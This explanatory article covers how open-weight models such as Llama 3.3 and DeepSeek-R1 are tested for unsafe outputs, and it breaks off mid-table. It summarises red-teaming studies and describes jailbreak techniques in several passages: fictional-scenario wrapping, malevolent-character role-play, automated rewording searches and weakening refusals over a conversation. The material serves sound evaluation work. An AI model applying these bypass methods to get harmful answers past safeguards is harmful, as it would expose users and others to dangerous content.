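# Testing open-weight language models for unsafe outputs: informal probing and systematic evaluation, with Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples

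## Open-weight models, unsafe outputs and the terms of testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and then run or alter on their own hardware. Weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight language models, which produce text in response to text that a user types. Both companies trained their models to avoid harmful answers, but the models sometimes still produce them. To test for such outputs, one person may type a few alarming requests into a model on a home computer, while a laboratory may run thousands of fixed requests under recorded conditions and score every output.

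Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, run only on servers that a company controls. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your dealings with it. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and block outputs. A reporter explains in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that once a model runs on a private computer, its developer cannot see what anyone asks it.

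Developers can publish a model's weights without documenting its training data. *Llama 3.3*, from the European Open Source AI Index, reports finding no documentation of the data behind Meta's model. *DeepSeek R1*, from the same index, reaches much the same conclusion, though DeepSeek describes some of its data in outline. An outsider therefore cannot look up which harmful requests a developer trained against, and can only find out by testing the model.

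### How developers make a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model so that it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to Meta's model card for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, the documentation page that accompanies the download, the company used about 15 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath R1. A model at this stage continues text, and the developer has not yet trained it to answer questions or decline them.

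Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant. The developer first shows the model requests paired with good answers and adjusts its parameters until its outputs resemble those answers (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model generates answers, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. The scoring system is often a second model, called a reward model, trained on human preferences.

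Safety training, the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, uses the same two methods. Meta combined examples from human contractors with machine-written ones, including borderline requests and requests designed to make the model fail. It also tried to reduce refusals of harmless requests. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model responses, labelled each response safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained a reward model on the labels. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before its final answer, and DeepSeek graded both for safety. It added this grading late in training, using reward models for general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the reward models.

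Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse unsafe requests, stored in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. No separate component inspects each request. Unusual wording can therefore bypass this tendency, and further training can weaken it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge both risks for R1.

### Which models the names cover

The name "Llama 3.3" refers to a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released on 6 December 2024. It has 70 billion parameters, handles only text, and was instruction-tuned and safety-trained before release. Meta published no pretrained-only version, and Hugging Face, where most people download such models, lists the older Llama-3.1-70B as the base model for Llama 3.3.

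"DeepSeek-R1" can mean several things. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the full model together with six distilled ones. A distilled model is a smaller or older model that a developer has trained further on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek took existing models from two other families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and trained each on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated. DeepSeek's paper and its model card agree on the parentage:

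| Model | Parameters | Built from | DeepSeek's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | supervised and reinforcement learning, with a safety reward |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | supervised only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | supervised only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | supervised only |
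| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | supervised only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | supervised only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | supervised only |

The last column matters for safety testing because the versions of R1 differ in their safety training. DeepSeek used its safety reward model on the full R1 and applied no reinforcement learning to the distilled versions. Any caution in a distilled model must therefore come from its parent or from cautious answers among the 800,000 samples. R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from a model that Meta had already safety-trained, while DeepSeek's licence notes on the model card identify the parent of the 8-billion-parameter version as the plain pretrained Llama. So a harmful answer from "R1" could reflect DeepSeek's safety training, Meta's, or next to none, depending on which version gave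 it. Only testing can show how much of Meta's safety training survived DeepSeek's further training.

Size decides which of these a home user can run. Dell offers the full R1 to its business customers and lists it for servers with data-centre processors. Even at one byte per parameter, the full model needs about 671 gigabytes of memory. The files of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, at two bytes per parameter, come to about 141 gigabytes, still far too large for an ordinary computer. Quantization, storing the parameters at lower precision, shrinks the files further. At four bits each, 70 billion parameters take up roughly 35 gigabytes, and 14 billion take up roughly 7, small enough for a good consumer graphics card. Someone who reports having run "R1" at home has therefore almost certainly run a distilled model, quite possibly a quantized copy that a third party prepared.

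### Where the two models stand in late 2026

Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 are no longer among the leading models. Around the start of October 2026, CBS News used Moonshot's Kimi K3 as its example of a powerful open-weight model. Moonshot ranks K3 behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but ahead of some closed models on certain tasks. Dell has marked R1 as deprecated. In May 2026, NPR, citing the International AI Safety Report, put open-weight models as a group less than a year behind closed ones. Llama 3.3 and R1 were both more than a year old by then.

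People keep using them anyway. In June 2026 Hugging Face counted 811,241 downloads of Llama 3.3 over the preceding month, along with 615 fine-tuned versions and 148 quantized ones. Companies also build on it. NVIDIA's *Llama-3_3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1_5* (July 2025), for example, is a smaller model derived from Llama 3.3. People whose hardware and software already work with a model have little reason to switch, and no company can withdraw the copies they hold.

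Meta describes Llama 3.3 as a static model, so a researcher can load the same weights two years later and rerun an old experiment, whereas a hosted model may change without notice.

### What arrives with a download

In early 2025, DeepSeek's repository for R1-Distill-Llama-70B contained 17 weight files, a short configuration file, files for converting text into tokens, a licence and a page of documentation, but no content filter.

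A chat model also needs a chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. The developer trained the model on conversations in that pattern, and chat programs normally apply it without the user seeing it. People who assemble their own set-up can leave it out. Unsloth, which repackages models for home use, opens its instructions for a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 by reminding users to include the markers. Without them, the model receives text in a form that its instruction tuning never covered, and this may be the only reason for a strange output.

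A test also depends on settings such as the system prompt and the temperature. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Near zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. For the R1 family, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 and no system prompt, and it advises anyone measuring performance to average the results of several runs. A user may never read these recommendations. Suggested settings also differ between copies of the same model. Meta's sample code for Llama 3.3 includes a playful system prompt and leaves the temperature unset, while the sample code in Red Hat's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* sets it to 0.7 and uses no system prompt, so two people who each ran "Llama 3.3 with the defaults"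 may have used different settings.

The largest difference between home and hosted use is the external filter, software around a hosted model that blocks or withdraws unsafe text. Guo and colleagues describe the one on DeepSeek's own service. After each exchange, the service compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If a word matches, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with written safety standards, and V3's output determines whether the service retracts the exchange. In the paper, DeepSeek advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar filter. The model card has no section on safety, so a person who reads only the card would not learn that the filter exists.

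Meta warns in the Llama 3.3 model card that Llama 3.3 and other large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should add safeguards as their use requires. Meta offers three safeguards as separate downloads: Llama Guard 3, a model that screens both the incoming request and the outgoing answer, and two tools called Prompt Guard and Code Shield. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested the safety of Llama models with Llama Guard 3 attached. Good results in those tests are weak evidence of how the model behaves without Llama Guard 3 on a home computer, which is what most hobbyists are testing.

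### What counts as an unsafe output

DeepSeek's filter uses eleven written standards, covering problems that range from bomb-making to invented phone numbers and promises to send an email on the user's behalf. The outputs that worry people who test open-weight models fall mostly into three kinds, which cause harm in different ways.

Usable instructions for harm include directions for making weapons or drugs and for breaking into computers. The damage they do depends on whether they are correct. Confident but wrong directions show that safety training failed to stop the model, but they may help nobody, and often only an expert can tell that they are wrong. Hateful or manipulative text includes slurs, bigotry, and writing meant to frighten, deceive or push someone towards self-harm, and it can do damage without being technically accurate. Graphic depiction, the third kind, means explicit violence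 or sex, often within a story.

Developers differ most over graphic content. DeepSeek's standards rule out violent and pornographic content in general terms. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.3 prohibits incitement to violence, the sexual exploitation of children and the illegal supply of obscene material to minors, but it does not prohibit violent or sexual writing as such. A gory scene in a horror story could therefore fail DeepSeek's review without breaking Meta's rules. A tester who calls such a scene "unsafe" is choosing one standard over another, perhaps without realizing it.

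Guo and colleagues classify a model's response separately from the request, as unsafe, safe or a rejection. An unsafe response fails the ethical and safety standards. A safe response engages with the question, acknowledges the risk and offers suitable cautions. In a rejection, the model declines or the filter responds instead. If someone asks how to hurt themselves, for example, a model might supply a method, decline in one line, or talk about the distress behind the question and point to help. Only the first response is unsafe, but the other two also differ, and in one of its tests DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe one. Under DeepSeek's standards, dangerous content remains a violation even with a warning attached.

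### Informal probing and systematic evaluation

Informal probing means trying prompts by hand without a fixed prompt list, recorded settings or a scoring rule. The tester chooses each prompt in light of the last output, stops when something striking appears, and usually keeps that output. This lets the tester follow leads that no prepared list contains, but without a count of attempts, nobody can calculate how often the model produces unsafe outputs. A reader who sees a screenshot of one graphic output cannot tell whether it came on the first attempt or the fiftieth, or whether the tester had changed the system prompt.

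Systematic evaluation means running a stated prompt set under recorded settings and scoring every output by a stated rule. DeepSeek's in-house safety test shows the preparation this requires. Its staff divided unsafe content into 28 subcategories, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in total. The judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is unsafe) was a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which put every response into one of the three classes. DeepSeek reports that it agreed with human reviewers on more than 95 per cent of a sample. Because the questions and the judge are specified, others can examine and dispute either one.

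Informal probing and systematic evaluation can each help improve the other. Meta ran repeated red-teaming exercises, in which specialists tried by hand to draw harmful behaviour out of its models, and used the findings to improve its fixed tests and safety training data. One of the public test sets DeepSeek used to evaluate R1 consists of material that Anthropic collected during its own red-teaming.

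A systematic evaluation usually produces an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge scored the output as unsafe. The requests may be blunt, or they may be jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests reworded or wrapped so that the model is less likely to refuse. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. A one-shot rate is based on one output per request. For an any-of-K rate, the evaluator generates K outputs per request and counts a success if any of them is unsafe. If a model gives an unsafe answer to some request 5 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A person at home who presses "regenerate" until something alarming appears is running an any-of-K test, generally without counting the attempts.

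## What people find when they probe a model by hand

Early in 2025 a member of an online forum described running the 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at home. The user noticed that the model was much more likely to give a generic brush-off to the first message of a new session, and that after that it seemed to have very few guardrails. It produced a harsh essay on Tiananmen Square, a very general account of how to make an explosive, balanced views on Israel and Palestine, and other outputs the user called "spicy". Once, when the user misspelled "Israelis", the model defended the Chinese government's treatment of a nonexistent group.

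The post is fairly detailed for its kind. Somebody who wanted to repeat the session would still lack most of what they needed.

### A home session, step by step

The forum user named the downloaded model and knew it was a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The findings therefore do not carry over to the full R1, which is nearly fifty times larger.

Other users know less about which file they are running. In updawg's forum thread *DeepSeek's safety guardrails failed every test researchers threw at its AI chatbot*, one participant explains that Ollama, a free program for running models at home, downloads the weights and opens a conversation after a short command containing the name "deepseek-r1". The name doesn't specify a size, so the user gets the default version and may then describe it to others as "R1". Users can also leave out the numerical precision of the weights, as the user of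 the 14-billion-parameter model did. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), by contrast, started with an 8-billion-parameter version and on 21 January 2025 moved to a 34-gigabyte copy of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, giving the full file name, which shows that Unsloth packaged it and quantized it to about three bits per parameter. A participant in another thread, *Building a personal private AI computer on a budget*, also named an exact file, a four-bit copy of the 32-billion-parameter version. This participant expected larger versions to resist more but had never downloaded one to check.

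Next the tester types a request, say for a graphic scene of violence. The tester sees the request and the reply, but rarely writes down the chat template, system prompt and temperature that the program applied. Many people also paraphrase their requests, as the forum user did, so a reader cannot send the same words. The record also lacks the conversation history. Chat programs normally feed the whole conversation back into the model with each new message, so a fifth request arrives with the four earlier requests and their replies.

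That could explain the forum user's most interesting finding. Once a conversation contains several compliant answers, another compliant answer may be the most likely continuation. But the user may also have opened sessions with the harshest requests, learned over time which wording worked, or met a few early refusals by chance. Sending the same request as the first message in twenty new sessions and as the fifth message in twenty others would do much to separate these explanations. They can't be separated using the post because the user did not count sessions.

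After a refusal, testers usually reword the request. One participant in updawg's thread found that a 7-billion-parameter copy predictably refused to write malicious software when asked outright, but tried to help when the request was wrapped in an invented scenario. In most sessions, the wording, the place in the conversation, and the random variation in the reply all change between the refusal and the success. Testers also tend to forget the wordings that failed and any repeated tries of the same wording.

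*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were probing models by hand in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Their jobs ranged from senior research scientist to inventory work at a cannabis farm. Most did it out of curiosity and for fun, with some concern about harm, and the researchers describe the participants' approach as an "alchemist mindset". From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques, far more than one person is likely to think of in an evening. People posted screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit, and a few prolific users' collections became reference material even for the companies that had built the models.

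Keeping only the striking outputs distorts the record the most. Suppose 1,000 people each send one graphic request to a model that gives an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time. About five people get an unsafe answer and post it. If ten people try a model that fails half the time, about five also get one and post it. A reader who sees five screenshots cannot tell which model fails more often, because nobody posts the refusals.

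### Anthropic's crowd of 2022

Companies and universities have tried to keep the inventiveness of hand probing while recording the details that home testers leave out. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually well-documented attempt at Anthropic. The company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks on its own models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. Each attack was a conversation, mostly of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to produce a harmful reply. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

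Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. Someone comparing two models at home has neither safeguard. Random assignment makes a skilled or persistent attacker as likely to get one model as another, so a difference in results is more likely to reflect the models. With this design, they found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types they tested showed no such trend.

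The crowd was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some of them reused a template, changing a word or two each time to finish more paid tasks. The researchers checked for distortion and found that neither prolific nor especially skilled workers had skewed the main results.

Raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers reread a random sample of 1,000 conversations and gave their own ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Among the original attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Among the three reviewers alone, the yes-or-no ratings gave the highest value, 0.55. A home tester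 who rates conversations alone cannot see how often others would disagree.

Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Anthropic asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took those instructions and four other sets written for human testers, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to an attacker model, kept the attack method constant, and ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when the level of detail was in between. Attacks also succeeded more often with instructions that gave examples of harm, and less often with instructions that defined harm explicitly. Because the attacker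 was a model, the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. But if wording matters this much, a home tester's own unwritten idea of what to look for must also shape the findings.

### Ten testers and 670 conversations

In *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models*, Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues (2025) worked more like someone probing a model at home. They tested DeepSeek-R1 alongside OpenAI's closed model o3-mini and Salamandra 7B, a small open model from ALIA, the Spanish government's public AI programme. The ten testers, from two Spanish universities, were five professors, three doctoral students, a statistician and a technician. They worked in Spanish, and three of them also tested Salamandra in Basque.

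The team held two three-hour sessions. On 12 February 2025 they looked for bias in eight categories, including religion, age and profession. A week later they looked for unsafe answers in 14 categories, including drugs and weapons, financial crime and offensive language. Each tester had a list of topics in order of priority, and the orders differed so that if one tester didn't reach a topic, another would already have worked on it. Between the assigned blocks, testers could explore freely for 15 minutes.

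A tester talked to the model until it failed or the tester accepted its answer as appropriate, then filled in a form. When the model refused, the tester could try another approach. A second team member then reviewed the conversations flagged as failures and disagreed with the first on only two, a kappa of 0.956. This kappa is far higher than Anthropic's, but the second reviewer had an easier task. Anthropic's reviewers rated a random mixture of successful and unsuccessful attacks, while this reviewer checked only the flagged conversations and so could not catch failures the first tester had missed.

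Of the 670 conversations, the team judged 254 inappropriate, or 37.9 per cent. The rates by model were 29.5 per cent for o3-mini, 31.7 per cent for R1 and 50.6 per cent for Salamandra. The counts behind them show how unevenly the work fell, with Salamandra's two languages listed separately:

| Model | All conversations | Bias | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 103 of 349 (29.5%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) | 73 of 208 (35.1%) |
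| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Salamandra, Spanish | 78 of 181 (43.1%) | 34 of 87 (39.1%) | 39 of 72 (54.2%) |
| Salamandra, Basque | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 24 of 44 (54.5%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |

The first column also includes 41 conversations about other problems, mostly politics. R1 and o3-mini had similar overall failure rates, but R1 did better on bias and worse on safety. About 60 per cent of the testers' o3-mini conversations were about safety, compared with only half of their R1 conversations. If R1 had been tested on o3-mini's mix of topics and still failed at its own rate on each, its overall failure rate would have been about 35 per cent.

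The R1 figures are all uncertain, though, because they come from only 60 conversations. DeepSeek's servers were overloaded for much of both sessions, and the testers moved on to other models when R1 did not respond. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could have moved a result, runs from about 20 to 45 per cent for R1's overall rate and from about 25 to 35 per cent for o3-mini's. R1 failed in all four conversations about drug abuse, but a model that failed 47 per cent of the time would do the same about one time in twenty. Romero-Arjona and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions about individual kinds of bias in R1.

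The R1 results also concern a different product from the one people run on a home computer. Both teams used DeepSeek's official chat website, where DeepSeek runs an external filter, while Salamandra ran on the testers' own computers or a university server. The Spanish team found R1 censoring discussion of Chinese government policy, while the forum user got a harsh essay on Tiananmen Square from a Qwen-derived model with no filter around it. These results do not contradict each other, and the differences in model and filtering may help explain them.

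Finally, the 31.7 per cent describes how ten particular people fared over six hours, and it would probably have been different with other testers, or with the same ones on a better day. It is neither a one-shot rate nor an any-of-K rate, because the testers could take as many turns as they wished, and the number they took varied with their patience and skill.

### Ten prompts and 17 models

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used a fixed set of prompts instead. For *The Safety Divide*, which Jewish Insider (2025) covered that December, ADL researchers wrote ten prompts by hand and sent each one ten times to each of 17 open models, for 1,700 responses in all. They wrote as a savvy but non-technical user trying to get past the safeguards. Some prompts asked directly for antisemitic or dangerous material, while others gave a pretext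 such as a research report. The headline of Gilson's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* adds "if you feed them a really elaborate prompt". That is a fair caveat about how widely the results apply, although a determined user would go to the same trouble.

A program scored the responses by searching for typical refusal phrases, for evasions such as a disclaimer followed by the forbidden content, and for words associated with violence, crime, hatred or sex. ADL combined the three rates into a "guardrail score", a weighted average that rises with refusals and falls with evasions and harmful content. The weights varied by prompt because ADL expected an outright refusal of some requests and a careful answer to others. Among the open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 lowest, with 57.

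When models were asked for synagogue addresses in an Ohio city and nearby gun shops, 44 per cent of responses counted as harmful. Most of the addresses were wrong, but ADL was concerned that the models supplied them at all. The harmful share was 68 per cent for a request about untraceable firearms and 14 per cent for a request for Holocaust denial. No open model refused a prompt built on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory.

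Llama 3.3 had the lowest evasion rate, at zero, and Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of harmful content, at 5 per cent. Among the DeepSeek models, ADL singles out the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version, the smallest of the family. It refused less often than any other model, and one of its answers was partly nonsense. A model of that size can fail to refuse a request and still not answer it usefully, and a refusal rate does not distinguish such answers from useful ones.

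ADL's scores depend heavily on its scoring method. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 99 by refusing nearly everything, so ADL left it out of most of its results. The closed GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5, also closed, scored 75, below Phi-4. ADL suspects that GPT-5 lost points partly because OpenAI designed it to give partial, safer answers where GPT-4o refused. The scoring also counted words such as "racist" and "discriminate" as harmful, though a good answer condemning a stereotype might well contain them. ADL's researchers reviewed responses by hand to limit such errors but acknowledge that some remained.

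By the definitions used here, the ADL test falls between informal probing and systematic evaluation. It has a prompt list, a count and a scoring rule, but ADL did not report temperatures, system prompts or other settings. Its researchers call it an exploratory case study and write that it "was not designed to be fully reproducible". ADL followed it with a much larger index in January 2026 (date from OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism*, 2026). According to Australian Jewish News' *New ADL study on LLMs*, the index covers more than 25,000 chats with six major models, including DeepSeek and Llama, evaluated by both humans and AI.

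### What ten tries can establish

Running one prompt ten times on one model is more thorough than relying on a screenshot, but it still establishes little, as a short calculation by hand can show.

Suppose a tester collects ten outputs and none is unsafe. If the outputs are independent and the true share of unsafe outputs is p, the chance of ten safe ones in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.26. Ten safe outputs therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly 26 per cent. A model that gives an unsafe output one time in five would still produce ten safe outputs in a row about 11 per cent of the time.

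Suppose a tester reads ten outputs and finds one unsafe. The estimated rate of unsafe outputs is 10 per cent, but the two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, so the model might almost never fail or might fail nearly half the time. In a sample of ten, a tester would see one or more unsafe outputs only 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, and one or none only 2.5 per cent of the time if it were at the upper end.

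If a model gives no unsafe output in 20 tries, the upper bound on its true rate is 14 per cent. The bound falls to 3 per cent after 100 clean tries and 1 per cent after about 300, or roughly three divided by the number of tries. Llama 3.3's evasion rate of zero over 100 responses would put its true rate below 3 per cent if the responses were independent. They were ten repeats each of ten prompts, so the uncertainty about other prompts is wider.

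Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Suppose model A produces no unsafe outputs in ten and model B produces three. If the two were equally unsafe and produced three unsafe outputs between them, all three would come from the same model about 21 per cent of the time. The split would have to reach none against five, which would occur about 3 per cent of the time given five unsafe outputs in total, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

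These figures assume that the tester decided beforehand how many tries to make, but home testers usually stop when something alarming appears. If a model's true rate of unsafe outputs is 5 per cent, and a tester keeps going until the first one and then divides one by the number of tries, the estimate averages about 16 per cent over many sessions. That is about three times the true rate, because occasional hits on the first or second try pull the average up. If the tester also adapts each prompt to the last reply, the tries are no longer independent, and no simple formula gives a correct interval.

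### One output as proof

A single output can answer some questions. If a developer claims that a model never gives instructions for violence, one authentic counterexample refutes the claim, however many refusals came before it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) severely criticize how researchers compare attack success rates, but they explicitly exempt this use of red-teaming, which they call a kind of "existence proof", valuable for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for.

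While a crowd produced 38,961 attacks for Anthropic, the company's own staff probed the models informally and found that asking a model to play a malevolent character drew out offensive text. The crowd's data contained no attacks of that type and no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, though the models had trained partly on code. An automated scan can send thousands of prompts, but only ones that have already been written or generated. Microsoft's red team likewise describes its purpose, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), as going beyond benchmarks by imitating real attacks on complete products.

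People who test by hand also hold conversations with the model, which many formal tests skip. Of the 22 red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), 19 worked with single prompts and single answers. In its pilot test of 27 models, reported in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism sent each prompt once and did not try again after a refusal. It treats its figures as a lower bound because ordinary users start pushing back within minutes. If refusals do become less common after the first message, as the forum user reported, a test that sends only first messages would miss it.

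However, an output proves something only about the set-up that produced it. A screenshot headed "R1" may come from a distilled version, a copy altered to remove refusals, or a program that left out the chat template. Until somebody identifies the file and the settings, the output proves only that some configuration can produce such text.

Finding an unsafe output by hand does not show how often the behaviour occurs or which model is worse. Answering either question requires a count of all the attempts, and a comparison also requires similar attempts on each model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found that each had covered only a limited set of weaknesses and that the field had no common way of reporting results. A session that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because the tester may have been unimaginative or stopped after ten tries.

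The hardest thing to establish by hand is why a model's response changed. One home user asked a small distilled model a question about Tiananmen Square and got an answer, but a larger model refused. The user suspected the difference between versions, went back to the smaller model and found that it now refused too. The user briefly wondered whether someone had tampered with the files, then noticed that the refused questions contained a misspelling. When the user copied the question exactly from the old screenshot, it got an answer again. But the reply also mentioned the earlier question, so the model had received the old conversation along with the corrected spelling, and either could have made the difference.

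Other forum members blamed such refusals on Qwen's training or suspected that somebody had edited the system prompt. One of them asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the parent of the 14-billion-parameter version, about China in 1989 and got a fairly normal answer. This is some evidence that the refusals did not come from the parent model, but it is only one reply.

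## What fixed sets of harmful prompts found for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama

The forum users who argued about Tiananmen Square had each sent a different question, in a different conversation, to a different copy of the model. A fixed prompt set removes most of those differences. In the simplest design, the evaluator sends each prompt once, in a fresh conversation, and uses the judge's labels to calculate a one-shot rate, the share of outputs that failed. Some evaluators instead publish a safety score, the share that the judge accepted, so a score of 35 means that 65 per cent of the outputs failed.

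R1 went through many such tests in the year after its release, and the published rates of unsafe answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. None of the main tests included Llama 3.3 itself. Cisco tested the older and larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a team in Spain tested a model derived directly from Llama 3.3 under the name DeepSeek-R1.

### HarmBench and Cisco's 100 per cent

Several of these tests draw on HarmBench, a public collection that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024. Its text portion has 400 requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. Half of the requests stand alone, a quarter come with background text that makes them more specific, and a quarter ask for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. Each request has equal weight, so reproducing song lyrics counts against a model as much as giving usable directions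 for a weapon.

People run these 400 requests in different ways. According to the *HarmBench* page on the Stanford AIMS laboratory's site, the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a classifier built on Llama 2 as the judge. HELM, a Stanford project that publishes safety scores for many models, sends each request unchanged and uses its own classifier. A "HarmBench score" may therefore measure how well a model resists attacks, or only how it responds to direct requests.

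In January 2025, Cisco tested how well R1 resisted jailbreaks. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, ran the test with the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used a program that searches for jailbreak prompts by repeatedly rewording a request and keeping the wordings that come closest to working. They set the temperature to 0 so that the replies varied as little as possible, detected refusals automatically and had people verify the successes. Cisco reported that for each of the 50 requests, the program found a wording that R1 answered, an attack success rate of 100 per cent. The total cost was less than $50.

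SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the five other models in the comparison. Cisco's chart gives 96 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, 86 for GPT-4o, 64 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

With 50 successful attacks out of 50, the 95 per cent interval for R1's true attack success rate is about 93 to 100 per cent. That range applies only to this attack program, used on requests like these at temperature 0, and not to the same requests in plain words. The result also doesn't show that R1 is more vulnerable than Llama 3.1 405B, which resisted two of its 50 requests. If the two models were equally vulnerable and resisted two requests between them, one model would account for both about half the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between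 R1 and GPT-4o, which resisted seven.

Cisco counted a request as a success if the program found any wording that worked, so its figure is closer to an any-of-K rate than to a one-shot rate. The company did not state how many wordings the program could try, and that number strongly affects the result. If each wording had a one in ten chance of working, at least one of 30 would work about 96 per cent of the time, even though the model refused most of them.

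Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but its own comparison gives this little support. As a reader pointed out in the comments under the post, the attack worked almost as often on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta did not train with those methods. The o1 preview, which like R1 reasons at length before it answers, had the lowest attack success rate of the models compared.

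### How much copyright explains

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench on R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports safety scores with and without an external filter. With the filter, R1 scored 89.3, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83.3), o1 (84.0) and GPT-4o (72.7) in DeepSeek's tests. Without it, R1 scored 35.0. R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5 on the five other public test sets in the comparison, so HarmBench alone accounts for the fall in its average from 95.0 to 85.9 when DeepSeek removes the filter.

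DeepSeek attributes this result to copyright. For example, when a tester asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", R1 did not refuse, and the judge marked the reply unsafe. DeepSeek says R1 performed consistently well on safety benchmarks for other kinds of harm, such as discrimination and violence.

Copyright requests alone can't account for R1's score of 35 without its filter. They make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests, and R1 failed 65 per cent, or 260, so it must have failed at least 160 of the other 300. DeepSeek may have used a smaller set, since its HarmBench scores all end in .0, .3 or .7, as they would with 300 requests. If that set included all 100 copyright requests and 200 others, R1 still failed at least 95 of the 200. On either count, the unfiltered model gave unsafe answers to at least about half of the HarmBench requests unrelated to copyright, according to DeepSeek's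 judge.

### Plain questions, with and without the filter

DeepSeek's in-house test consists of 1,120 questions without jailbreak wording. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in each of the test's four broad categories for R1 and two models that DeepSeek tested alongside it.

| Category | R1 alone | R1 with filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
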